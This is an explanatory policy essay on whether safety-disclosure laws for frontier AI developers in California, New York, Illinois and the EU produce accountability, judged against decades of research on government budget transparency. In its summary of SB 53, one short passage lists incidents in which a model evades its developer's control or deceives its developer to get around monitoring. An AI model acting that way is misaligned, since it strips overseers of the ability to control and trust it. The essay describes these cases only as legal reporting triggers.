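# Do disclosure mandates for AI developers produce accountability? The evidence from fiscal transparency

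## What would it take for disclosure to produce accountability?

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish specified information or file it with an authority. Such mandates require food makers to print nutrition labels, listed companies to report their profits and losses, and factories to report the toxic chemicals they release. More recently, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish or file documents about safety.

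A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, tests and limits. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

Supporters of the new laws hope that disclosure will make developers answer for how they handle risk. The laws are too recent for anyone to measure this well, but governments have faced pressure to open their budgets for decades, and researchers have studied what followed. The 2025 global report from the International Budget Partnership, a non-profit that grades countries on how open their budgets are, is subtitled "Transparency Has Advanced, But Accountability Has Not Kept Pace".

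### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can find out what an organisation has done or how it makes decisions. Accountability is a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to someone else who can impose a consequence.

GSDRC, a research service for people who work in international development, splits the relationship between citizens and the state into two parts. Citizens can demand that the state justify its actions (answerability), and they can punish it if it falls short of some standard (enforceability). *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) draws a similar distinction, calling the duty to give answers "soft" accountability, which becomes "hard" only when sanctions are also possible. A finance minister who must explain an overspend to a parliamentary committee faces soft accountability, which becomes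 hard if the committee can also cut the ministry's budget. Likewise, an AI developer that must reply to a regulator's letter faces only soft accountability unless the regulator can also impose sanctions.

Fox doubts that transparency generates either kind of accountability by itself, because publication works largely through shame and some people and institutions cannot be shamed. The people who built the budget transparency movement in the 2000s were more hopeful. According to *Revisiting the Foundational Assumptions of Fiscal Transparency and Accountability Work* (Carothers and Brechenmacher, 2018), one of their starting assumptions was that greater transparency would tend to lead to greater accountability. Carothers and Brechenmacher think events have cast doubt on that assumption, since some governments reversed earlier gains in openness and some even used transparency rules to harass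 activists. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) finds a similar assumption behind many calls for openness about AI, and adds that partial disclosure may lull people into a false sense of security.

Disclosure can also fail before anyone asks for an answer. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation complies with the disclosure rules, or appears to, but obstacles to understanding keep the information from reaching its audience. It is effective when an audience can obtain, understand and use the information.

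Heald sketches how nominal and effective transparency can diverge over time. Both rise at first, but then effective transparency peaks and falls while nominal transparency keeps rising. Heald calls the gap between them a "transparency illusion". This can happen in at least two ways, and counting the documents disclosed under a law would not reveal either. Organisations that have to report learn what the assessors look for and get better at reporting in the approved style. The volume of material can also overwhelm its readers, sometimes because the discloser intends it to.

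The British government is Heald's main example. It scores well in international assessments of budget openness. Yet for years the Treasury kept off its balance sheet the liabilities from public-private partnerships, contracts in which private firms finance public projects and the state repays them over a long period. For more than 25 years the Treasury's stated reason for using these contracts was value for money. In May 2018 John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that the key motivation was to keep the liabilities off the balance sheet. Almost all of the contracts now appear in the government's financial accounts, though many are still left out of the budget totals and deficit figures. In *Fiscal transparency* (2003), Heald had already reported a gap between British rhetoric and practice, citing among other things how often officials changed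 the definitions of public spending. This is one scholar's reading of one country, and the diverging curves are a diagram with no data behind them. Still, the case shows that a government can score well for openness while keeping large, unwelcome liabilities out of its headline figures.

Heald also distinguishes event transparency, which is about results, from process transparency, which is about how an organisation works. Process transparency covers both written procedures and what staff do in particular cases. British universities publish long regulations on how they mark exams, but not the marks each examiner gave or how examiners settled their disagreements. A model card mostly offers event transparency. A safety framework is like the exam regulations. Outsiders can learn the procedure from it, but they need other evidence to learn how staff applied that procedure to a given model.

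### From a document to a change in conduct

The old theory behind disclosure is that sunshine is the best disinfectant. Fox, in *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, goes looking for the missing links between the sunshine and the disinfecting. Written out in full, the chain has about six steps:

1. The discloser publishes the information.
2. The information is true, and specific enough to check.
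3. Someone reads it and understands it.
4. That reader is in a position to act on it.
5. The reader's action costs the discloser something that the discloser cares about.
6. The discloser changes its conduct, and in the direction that lawmakers wanted.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007), a study of fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, gives the best-known account of the later steps. It describes an "action cycle" in which disclosers release information, users change their choices because of it, and disclosers notice those changes and respond. The book also distinguishes between a policy that has effects and a policy that is effective. If nutrition labels led shoppers to pick cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, for example, the labels would have changed behaviour without serving their purpose of reducing heart disease.

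On this account, people use new information when it is valuable to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy enough for them to understand. Los Angeles restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, so diners see it as they choose where to eat. The data sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals work much less well. In one study the book cites, workers could understand only about 60 percent of the sheets' content, and workers without a union often had nobody to ask. Many also had little prospect of changing jobs or persuading managers to use different chemicals, so for them the chain would have broken at step 4 even if the sheets had been clear.

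The reader who matters is often an intermediary, such as a journalist, campaign group, researcher or analyst, who turns disclosures into something that others can act on. Few mortgage applicants look at the lending data that American banks have to disclose, but community groups, economists and regulators found strong evidence of racial discrimination in it. Advocacy groups then compiled public cases against particular banks and negotiated with them. Banks were most responsive when they wanted to merge, because they then had to show that they met the requirements of a separate law on lending to local communities. So the disclosure law produced the evidence, but much of the pressure on banks in step 5 came from the other law.

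Disclosers respond only if the users' reaction affects something they value and they can tell what prompted it. The reaction also has to come early enough to influence their decision. American employers must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, and the notice is simple and relevant, but it does little to change the decision because the employer made it long before. Timing may matter for AI as well, since California's law requires a report when a new model comes out. Fung and colleagues examined eight of the American policies closely and found that the information had become a large part of how both users and disclosers make decisions in only two, corporate financial reporting and the restaurant grades.

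It is easy to underrate how quickly a chain like this loses strength. Here is an example with invented numbers, which merges the last three steps into one:

- The discloser publishes the document: probability 0.9.
- Given that, the document is true and specific: 0.6.
- Given that, someone reads and understands it: 0.5.
- Given all of that, the reader can act, and the action costs the discloser enough to change its conduct: 0.3.

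The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.081, or about 8 percent, even though none of the four probabilities looks hopelessly low on its own.

The same arithmetic shows roughly where effort would help most. Raising the first number from 0.9 to 1, so that publication is certain, increases the total from 8.1 to 9 percent. Raising the last number from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the total from 8.1 to 10.8 percent. In this example, improving the weakest step adds three times as much as guaranteeing publication. This is difficult for lawmakers because publication is the step that a statute can most directly require.

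The model is crude because real links affect one another. A developer that expects expert readers might write more carefully or more vaguely, and these choices would move the second number in opposite directions. A consequence may also come through a regulator, a court or the press, and having several routes makes it more likely.

### Changing course in anticipation

A bigger complication is that disclosure can work without the later steps. Fung and colleagues point out that managers often try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react, and cut pollution or tighten corporate governance before anyone demands it. Sometimes preparing the disclosure is enough, before any outsider reads it. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said this forced them to focus on the total for the first time.

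So the 8 percent could badly understate what a mandate achieves. But anticipation mostly depends on the later steps, because a discloser has to believe that they might happen. Suppose skipping a safety test would save a company $1 million, but the company would lose $20 million if the omission came to light. If it cares only about money, it will run the test when it puts the chance of exposure above 5 percent, so an expected chance of 8 percent is enough to deter it from skipping. If it has learned that hardly anyone reads these documents, and puts the chance at 2 percent, it will skip the test.

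An organisation that fears what disclosure will reveal may also change what it writes in the disclosure instead of how it behaves. It might comply with the rule but keep the unwelcome facts hard to find. This strategic opacity may look a lot like good behaviour to outsiders.

Deterrence also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a disclosure law has never led to a penalty, disclosers may have behaved well because they expected to get caught otherwise, or nobody may have been looking. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about conduct, not just a count of penalties. Research on government budgets has a good deal of such evidence, which ideally comes from places with more disclosure and places with less.

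### Why look at government budgets?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member governments' finances and lends to them, has promoted fiscal transparency since the 1990s. The IMF's *Fiscal Transparency* page defines the term as the "comprehensiveness, clarity, reliability, timeliness, and relevance" of what governments report publicly about the past, present and future state of their finances. The reports are meant for legislatures, markets and citizens, who need them to hold governments to account.

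International standards for such reporting date from 1998, when the IMF issued its Code of Good Practices on Fiscal Transparency. Under the Code, governments should define their internal roles clearly, inform the public about what they do, and prepare, carry out and report on their budgets openly. The IMF encouraged its members to follow the Code but did not require them to. In the early 2000s the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended full, timely and systematic disclosure of all relevant fiscal information in its Best Practices for Budget Transparency.

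Outside grading of governments' budget disclosure began in 2006 with the first Open Budget Survey. According to *The future of fiscal transparency* (Martínez Oriol and Ferreira, 2025), the survey at first mainly checked whether governments published the key budget documents and how complete these were. Later editions added questions on public participation and machine-readable data. The tenth edition, *Open Budget Survey 2025* (International Budget Partnership, 2025), covers 82 countries and gives separate scores for transparency, public participation, and oversight by legislatures and national audit offices.

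The IMF rewrote its Code in 2014 to reflect lessons from the global financial crisis and, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB 2019), added practices on natural resource revenue in 2019. The 2014 version was also the first to encourage governments to let citizens take part in budget debates. *The Impacts of Fiscal Openness* (de Renzio and Wehner 2017) uses "fiscal openness" to mean transparency and participation together. National law has moved more slowly on participation. In a review of budget laws in over a hundred countries, which the paper cites, more than half of the laws mentioned transparency but only seven provided for citizens to participate.

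Budgets are a useful comparison for AI disclosure for several reasons. The record is long, and *The Quest for Open and Accountable Budgets* (Krafchik, Renzio and Garg, 2025) reports that transparency has risen in many countries, so researchers can compare countries with one another and over time. Many budget documents are legally required, as are disclosures under the new AI rules. Governments also have strong motives to hide bad news, since a minister who faces an election or a nervous lender gains from a deficit that looks smaller than it is. Researchers have measured outcomes beyond the documents themselves, including debt, credit ratings, corruption and whether politicians win re-election. De Renzio and Wehner found 38 such studies published between 1991 and early 2015. AI companies differ from governments in ways that limit the comparison, but nothing close to that body of evidence exists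 yet for AI disclosure.

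## What must AI developers disclose, and to whom?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois then adopted most of its wording, so the three laws are largely the same.

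### Who has to disclose

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (such as single additions or multiplications). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

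The safety duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and the model would have to contribute materially in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
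- evading the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, falls outside this definition. So does a biased hiring tool.

### What the public can read

Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) from theft.

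The statute sets the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide which tests to run and how much danger is too much. The developer must then comply with whatever it publishes, and the state can sue if it does not. This gives the document some force, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than that it skipped a particular test it had promised to run before every release.

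SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material" change, which the law does not define, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. So a new policy could be in use for a month before outsiders learn of it.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their framework. A developer can meet these requirements by including all this information in a model card or system card.

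The law requires only summaries, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The duty also applies only to models released to third parties, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

### What only the state can read

For developers' internal use of their own models, SB 53 relies on confidential reporting instead. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

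Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
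- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur without harm to anyone or anything. The first category would not require a report of the theft of a leading model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with the model.

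The public can't obtain the incident reports or the internal risk summaries through California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents for the legislature and the governor, but it must anonymise and aggregate the information.

Under SB 53, developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law sets up no routine procedure for comparing that version with the published one.

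### Honesty, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Employees are best placed to notice a false statement because they know how the company applies its framework in practice. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without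 the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to others. The protections do not extend to reports that covered employees make to journalists or outside researchers.

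Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but faces no civil penalty under this part of the law if it doesn't.

The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. If a single maximum fine were the only cost of exposure, the company in the earlier example, which would save $1 million by skipping a safety test, would save money on average whenever the chance of a fine was below 100 percent. One episode could involve several violations. Customers or investors might also react more harshly than a court, but then their reaction would deter the company more than the statutory fine.

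### "Trust but verify"

Much of the thinking behind SB 53 comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics and policy experts that Newsom convened. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so the report argues that sensible policy starts by making that knowledge public. But tobacco and fossil fuel companies had internal evidence of harm that the public lacked, which suggests that the state should not simply take companies at their word. The report therefore recommends a "trust but verify" approach, stating that transparency alone is often insufficient and that outsiders need ways to check what companies claim.

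SB 53 implements the first half of this more fully than the second. The law's opening findings borrow several of the report's principles nearly word for word, with one telling difference. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The matching finding in SB 53 names only whistleblower protections and information sharing. The statute asks developers to describe how they use third parties, but it does not make them use any. (A separate California bill, SB 813, proposed a role for independent verifiers.)

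### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated set of amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The thresholds, framework and transparency report are essentially California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs in these ways:

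- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. The clock starts when they conclude that one has occurred or have enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has.
- Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers share the cost.
- Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.
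- Other penalties rise to as much as $3 million for each violation after the first.

The most important difference may be the office's power to make rules. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example on what developers must disclose after an incident, so New York could close a gap in the law without waiting for the legislature. But the law is no stronger than California's on verification, and it has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts.

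Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise describes a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

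According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's ownership statement and whistleblower rules apply from January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties for large developers apply from January 1, 2028. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the public documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated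 and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

The audit checks compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and it redacts the copy of the report that goes to the state. Still, someone outside the company will have compared the developer's public claims with its internal records, which neither California nor New York requires.

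The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws in effect set a national standard, because developers will release their most advanced models nationwide. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, Capitol News Illinois reported (Dougherty 2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

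Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the provider. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

Companies can show they comply with these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Signatories with systemic-risk models give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model around the time of its release. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days,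 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen. The Code also calls for independent external evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's limit for a single violation. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can understand the disclosures and act on them. But journalists and independent researchers may see less than they would in California.

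### Training data

California has another disclosure law, AB 2013, which concerns the data that developers use to train generative AI. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what developers have had to post since January 1, 2026. The law has 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how many data points they contain, at least roughly
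- whether they include personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when it collected the data

AB 2013's disclosure duty applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. Developers only have to give a high-level summary of their training data, so an illustrator might learn which datasets to look into but not whether a particular drawing was used. The law has no penalties of its own and would probably be enforced through California's general law against unfair competition.

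The table sets out who can see each document and whether the law requires anyone other than the developer to verify it.

| Document | Who sees it | Must anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and material changes to it (California, New York, Illinois) | Public, with redactions | Illinois only: annual audit from 2028 |
| Transparency report (same three states) | Public, with redactions | Illinois only: annual audit of large developers from 2028 |
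| Summaries of risk from internal use (same three states) | State authority only | Illinois only: the audit covers compliance with this duty |
| Critical safety incident reports (same three states) | State authority, which later reports anonymised, aggregated information | The authority must review them, but no law requires an independent investigation |
| Ownership statement (New York, Illinois) | State authority, which publishes a list of filers | No |
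| Audit report (Illinois) | Public and state authorities, with redactions | It is itself the check |
| Training data summary (California's AB 2013) | Public | No |
| Training content summary (EU) | Public | No routine check, but the AI Office can enforce the duty |
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office on request | No routine check, but the AI Office can investigate |
| Safety framework and model report (EU Code) | AI Office; public summaries where necessary | External evaluation of the model, with exceptions; the AI Office can also evaluate it |

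### Do the laws burden small developers?

The thresholds in the three state safety laws seem largely to exempt small companies. That is the usual reply to critics of disclosure mandates, who argue that paperwork burdens small companies most, because they have no compliance departments, and so protects incumbents. AGORA's text of SB 53 includes a finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

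Reaching the computing threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, so the work would take about 70 million chip-hours. The cost will fall as chips improve, but a company that can spend anything like this can afford to post seven facts about its model. The framework requirement, and Illinois's audit requirement, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it reaches the computing threshold itself.

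Under the exemption, a company with $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework, even if its model is very capable. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

The reply doesn't work for AB 2013, which has no threshold for company size, as Popular AI notes. A small team that substantially modifies a model and releases it to Californians for free has to write the same kind of summary as OpenAI.

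### Can a state compel this speech?

The other main objection is that disclosure mandates compel speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This objection would apply to companies of any size, so thresholds don't address it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company's complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property unconstitutionally.

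Whether a disclosure law withstands a court challenge depends largely on which legal test the courts apply. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes three. Under strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what someone says, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. The most lenient test, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service. These need only be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

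xAI wants strict scrutiny. California says that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports greater transparency on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

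California is winning so far. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of AB 2013 while the case proceeds, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because of its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", a phrase Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes from the order. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

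Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could endanger AI transparency laws nationwide, even if xAI (now SpaceXAI) loses. The company wants the courts to limit the *Zauderer* precedent to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. The Institute for Law & AI thinks accepting these arguments would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question.

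In one respect, the safety laws look more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than AB 2013, because a company's definition of unacceptable risk is partly an opinion, while the number of data points in a dataset is a fact. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit sided against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, partly because it compelled them to express views on contested subjects. However, SB 53 lets developers choose their own definitions, and the transparency reports it requires mostly describe tests and results. It is hard to say how a court would rule.

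### The federal government's tests

The federal government has taken almost the opposite approach to disclosure. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then test a model while there was still time to fix it. None of the three state laws requires officials to do this. But The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the arrangement works. The public therefore cannot judge how well officials test the models or what they do with the results. In California, by contrast, anyone can read a developer's summary of its own tests, although no official has to repeat them.

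## Does publishing budget information change what governments do?

Two systematic reviews, from 2017 and 2022, cover 70 studies of what happened when governments opened up their budgets. More openness is usually associated with better outcomes, but few of the studies can show that publication caused them.

### What the two reviews found

For their 2017 review, de Renzio and Wehner started with more than a hundred studies and kept 38 that tested the effects of government measures to open up budgets. Twenty-three were about transparency, 14 about public participation and one about both. In general, more transparent governments had smaller deficits, lower borrowing costs and less corruption.

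To know whether transparency caused any of this, researchers have to estimate what the same governments would have done without it. The best way is to choose at random which places get a reform. If that isn't possible, researchers can look for cases where chance or an administrative rule made the choice in a similar way. Only seven of the 38 studies used either method, and most of the seven were not about publishing budgets. Two tested ways of letting villagers choose local projects, two tested audits, and one tested how people react to different kinds of budget information. The other two, on school grants in Uganda and on economic information released through the IMF, come closest to testing whether publishing budget information changes what governments do.

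In *(When) Do Open Budgets Transform Lives?*, Haus, Wehner and de Renzio (2022) updated the review. They asked 55 researchers and practitioners for important work since 2015, gathered more than 200 papers and kept 32. Twelve of these offered convincing evidence about cause and effect. But nine of the twelve were about audits, one was about participation and two were about both, so none measured the effect of routine budget publication by itself.

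Haus and colleagues conclude that the case for open government in budgeting is "rapidly growing in strength". That is a fair description of the research on published audits, but strong evidence on ordinary budget documents had hardly increased.

Both reviews have ties to the movement for open budgets. The Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency, a network that promotes openness, funded the first. It commissioned the second with the International Budget Partnership, where de Renzio worked. The reviewers openly acknowledge weaknesses in the research, though. For example, researchers have examined successful reforms in more detail than unsuccessful ones, which would make openness look better than it is.

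### Deficits before elections

Some of the national evidence concerns elections. Before an election, a government may be tempted to borrow more to improve public services without raising taxes.

Alt and Lassen (2005), in *The Political Budget Cycle is Where You Can't See It*, model a government's temptation to hide borrowing before an election. Voters want competent politicians but can't observe competence directly. They see good services, which could come from either an able government or hidden borrowing. Alt and Lassen treat transparency as the probability that voters learn the true deficit before they vote. If voters learn it, they can work out how able the government is, so the extra borrowing wins it no votes.

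Suppose a government would gain 2 percentage points of the vote by borrowing, but only if voters don't see the true deficit. If there is a 25 percent chance that they will see it, the expected gain is 1.5 points. If the chance is 75 percent, the expected gain falls to 0.5 points, which may not be worth the cost of the debt.

Alt and Lassen scored the transparency of budget procedures in 19 OECD countries in the 1990s from 0 to 11. Japan scored 0, New Zealand 11, and the average was 4.2. They found that deficits grew around elections and shrank afterwards in the less transparent countries, but found no such cycle in the more transparent ones. De Renzio and Wehner put the swing in the less transparent countries at more than 1 percent of GDP, which is large given that the average deficit in the sample was just under 3 percent. *Does transparency mitigate the political budget cycle?* reports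 a similar pattern in 133 countries between 1970 and 2014.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of deficits, because thrift alone would make a government's deficits smaller every year and would not explain why the deficits of less transparent governments follow the electoral calendar. But most of the transparency score came from a single questionnaire in 1999, so Alt and Lassen could not check whether election-year borrowing fell in a country after it became more open. The voters who punish electioneering may also be the ones who insist on clear budgets.

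### Why comparing countries is weak evidence

This problem is more severe in research on credit ratings, which measure how likely a government is to repay its debts. According to de Renzio and Wehner, Hameed found in 2005 that more transparent governments had better ratings in a sample of 32 countries, and Arbatli and Escolano found the same in up to 56 countries in 2012. The later study suggests that transparency improves ratings in rich countries by improving the public finances, while in developing countries the link is more direct.

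However, the causation could easily run the other way. A finance minister has reason to publish clear figures when debt is low and to keep them vague when it is high. Healthy finances would then produce both the transparency and the good rating.

Comparing governments that publish their accounts with those that don't can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 governments have debts of 40 percent of GDP, another 20 have debts of 90 percent, and publication has no effect on debt. Sixteen of the low-debt governments choose to publish full accounts, but only four of the high-debt governments do. Average debt is then 50 percent of GDP among the governments that publish and 80 percent among those that don't. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that transparency cuts debt by 30 percentage points. Yet if a treaty forced all 40 governments to publish, their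 average debt would stay at 65 percent.

A government's finances seem to affect how transparent it is. *The Causes of Fiscal Transparency* (Alt, Lassen and Rose, 2006) followed budget procedures in the American states over three decades and found that past debt and budget imbalances influenced how transparent a state was. States also tended to be more transparent where the parties competed on more equal terms or shared power.

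A third factor could also explain a correlation. For example, a capable finance ministry may both produce clear accounts and keep spending under control. Researchers can adjust for differences between countries that they have measured, but they have no good measure of many of the differences that matter. Following the same countries over time helps, because permanent differences between them then no longer affect the comparison. Eight of the 38 studies in the 2017 review only compared countries at one point in time.

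The transparency scores may also be wrong. Some rely on what governments reported about themselves, and de Renzio and Wehner warn that nobody checked these answers very thoroughly. A government that exaggerates its openness in its documents could exaggerate it in a questionnaire too.

The many correlations in the same direction are still some evidence that publishing budget information changes what governments do, particularly when they follow a pattern that theory predicts, as the election-year deficits do. But a lawmaker can't use them to estimate how much a reluctant government would change if a law required it to publish.

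### Borrowing costs and the IMF's timetable

*Does Transparency Pay?* (Glennerster and Shin, 2008) avoids part of this problem. IMF staff assess most member countries' economies about once a year. Their full reports were confidential until 1999, when the IMF began to let governments publish them. The order in which governments faced this choice depended mainly on the IMF's existing timetable. For instance, Colombia published its report in December 1999 and Poland in March 2000 because the IMF had last discussed them in December 1998 and March 1999.

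Glennerster and Shin could therefore compare how a country's borrowing costs changed around its turn with how they changed in other countries at the same time. Governments could still refuse to publish, and those with good news were more likely to agree. So Glennerster and Shin predicted each government's decision from the timetable and from lasting features of the country, which recent good news could not have affected.

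They studied 23 emerging economies from January 1999 to June 2002. Besides the annual reports, they included two other reforms: IMF reports on whether a country met international standards in areas such as banking supervision, and a commitment to release accurate economic statistics more often. When countries became more transparent, their credit spreads, the extra interest they pay compared with the United States, fell by 11 percent on average. A government with a spread of 6 percentage points would save 0.66 points, or $66 million a year on $10 billion of new debt. The gains were larger for countries that started out less transparent.

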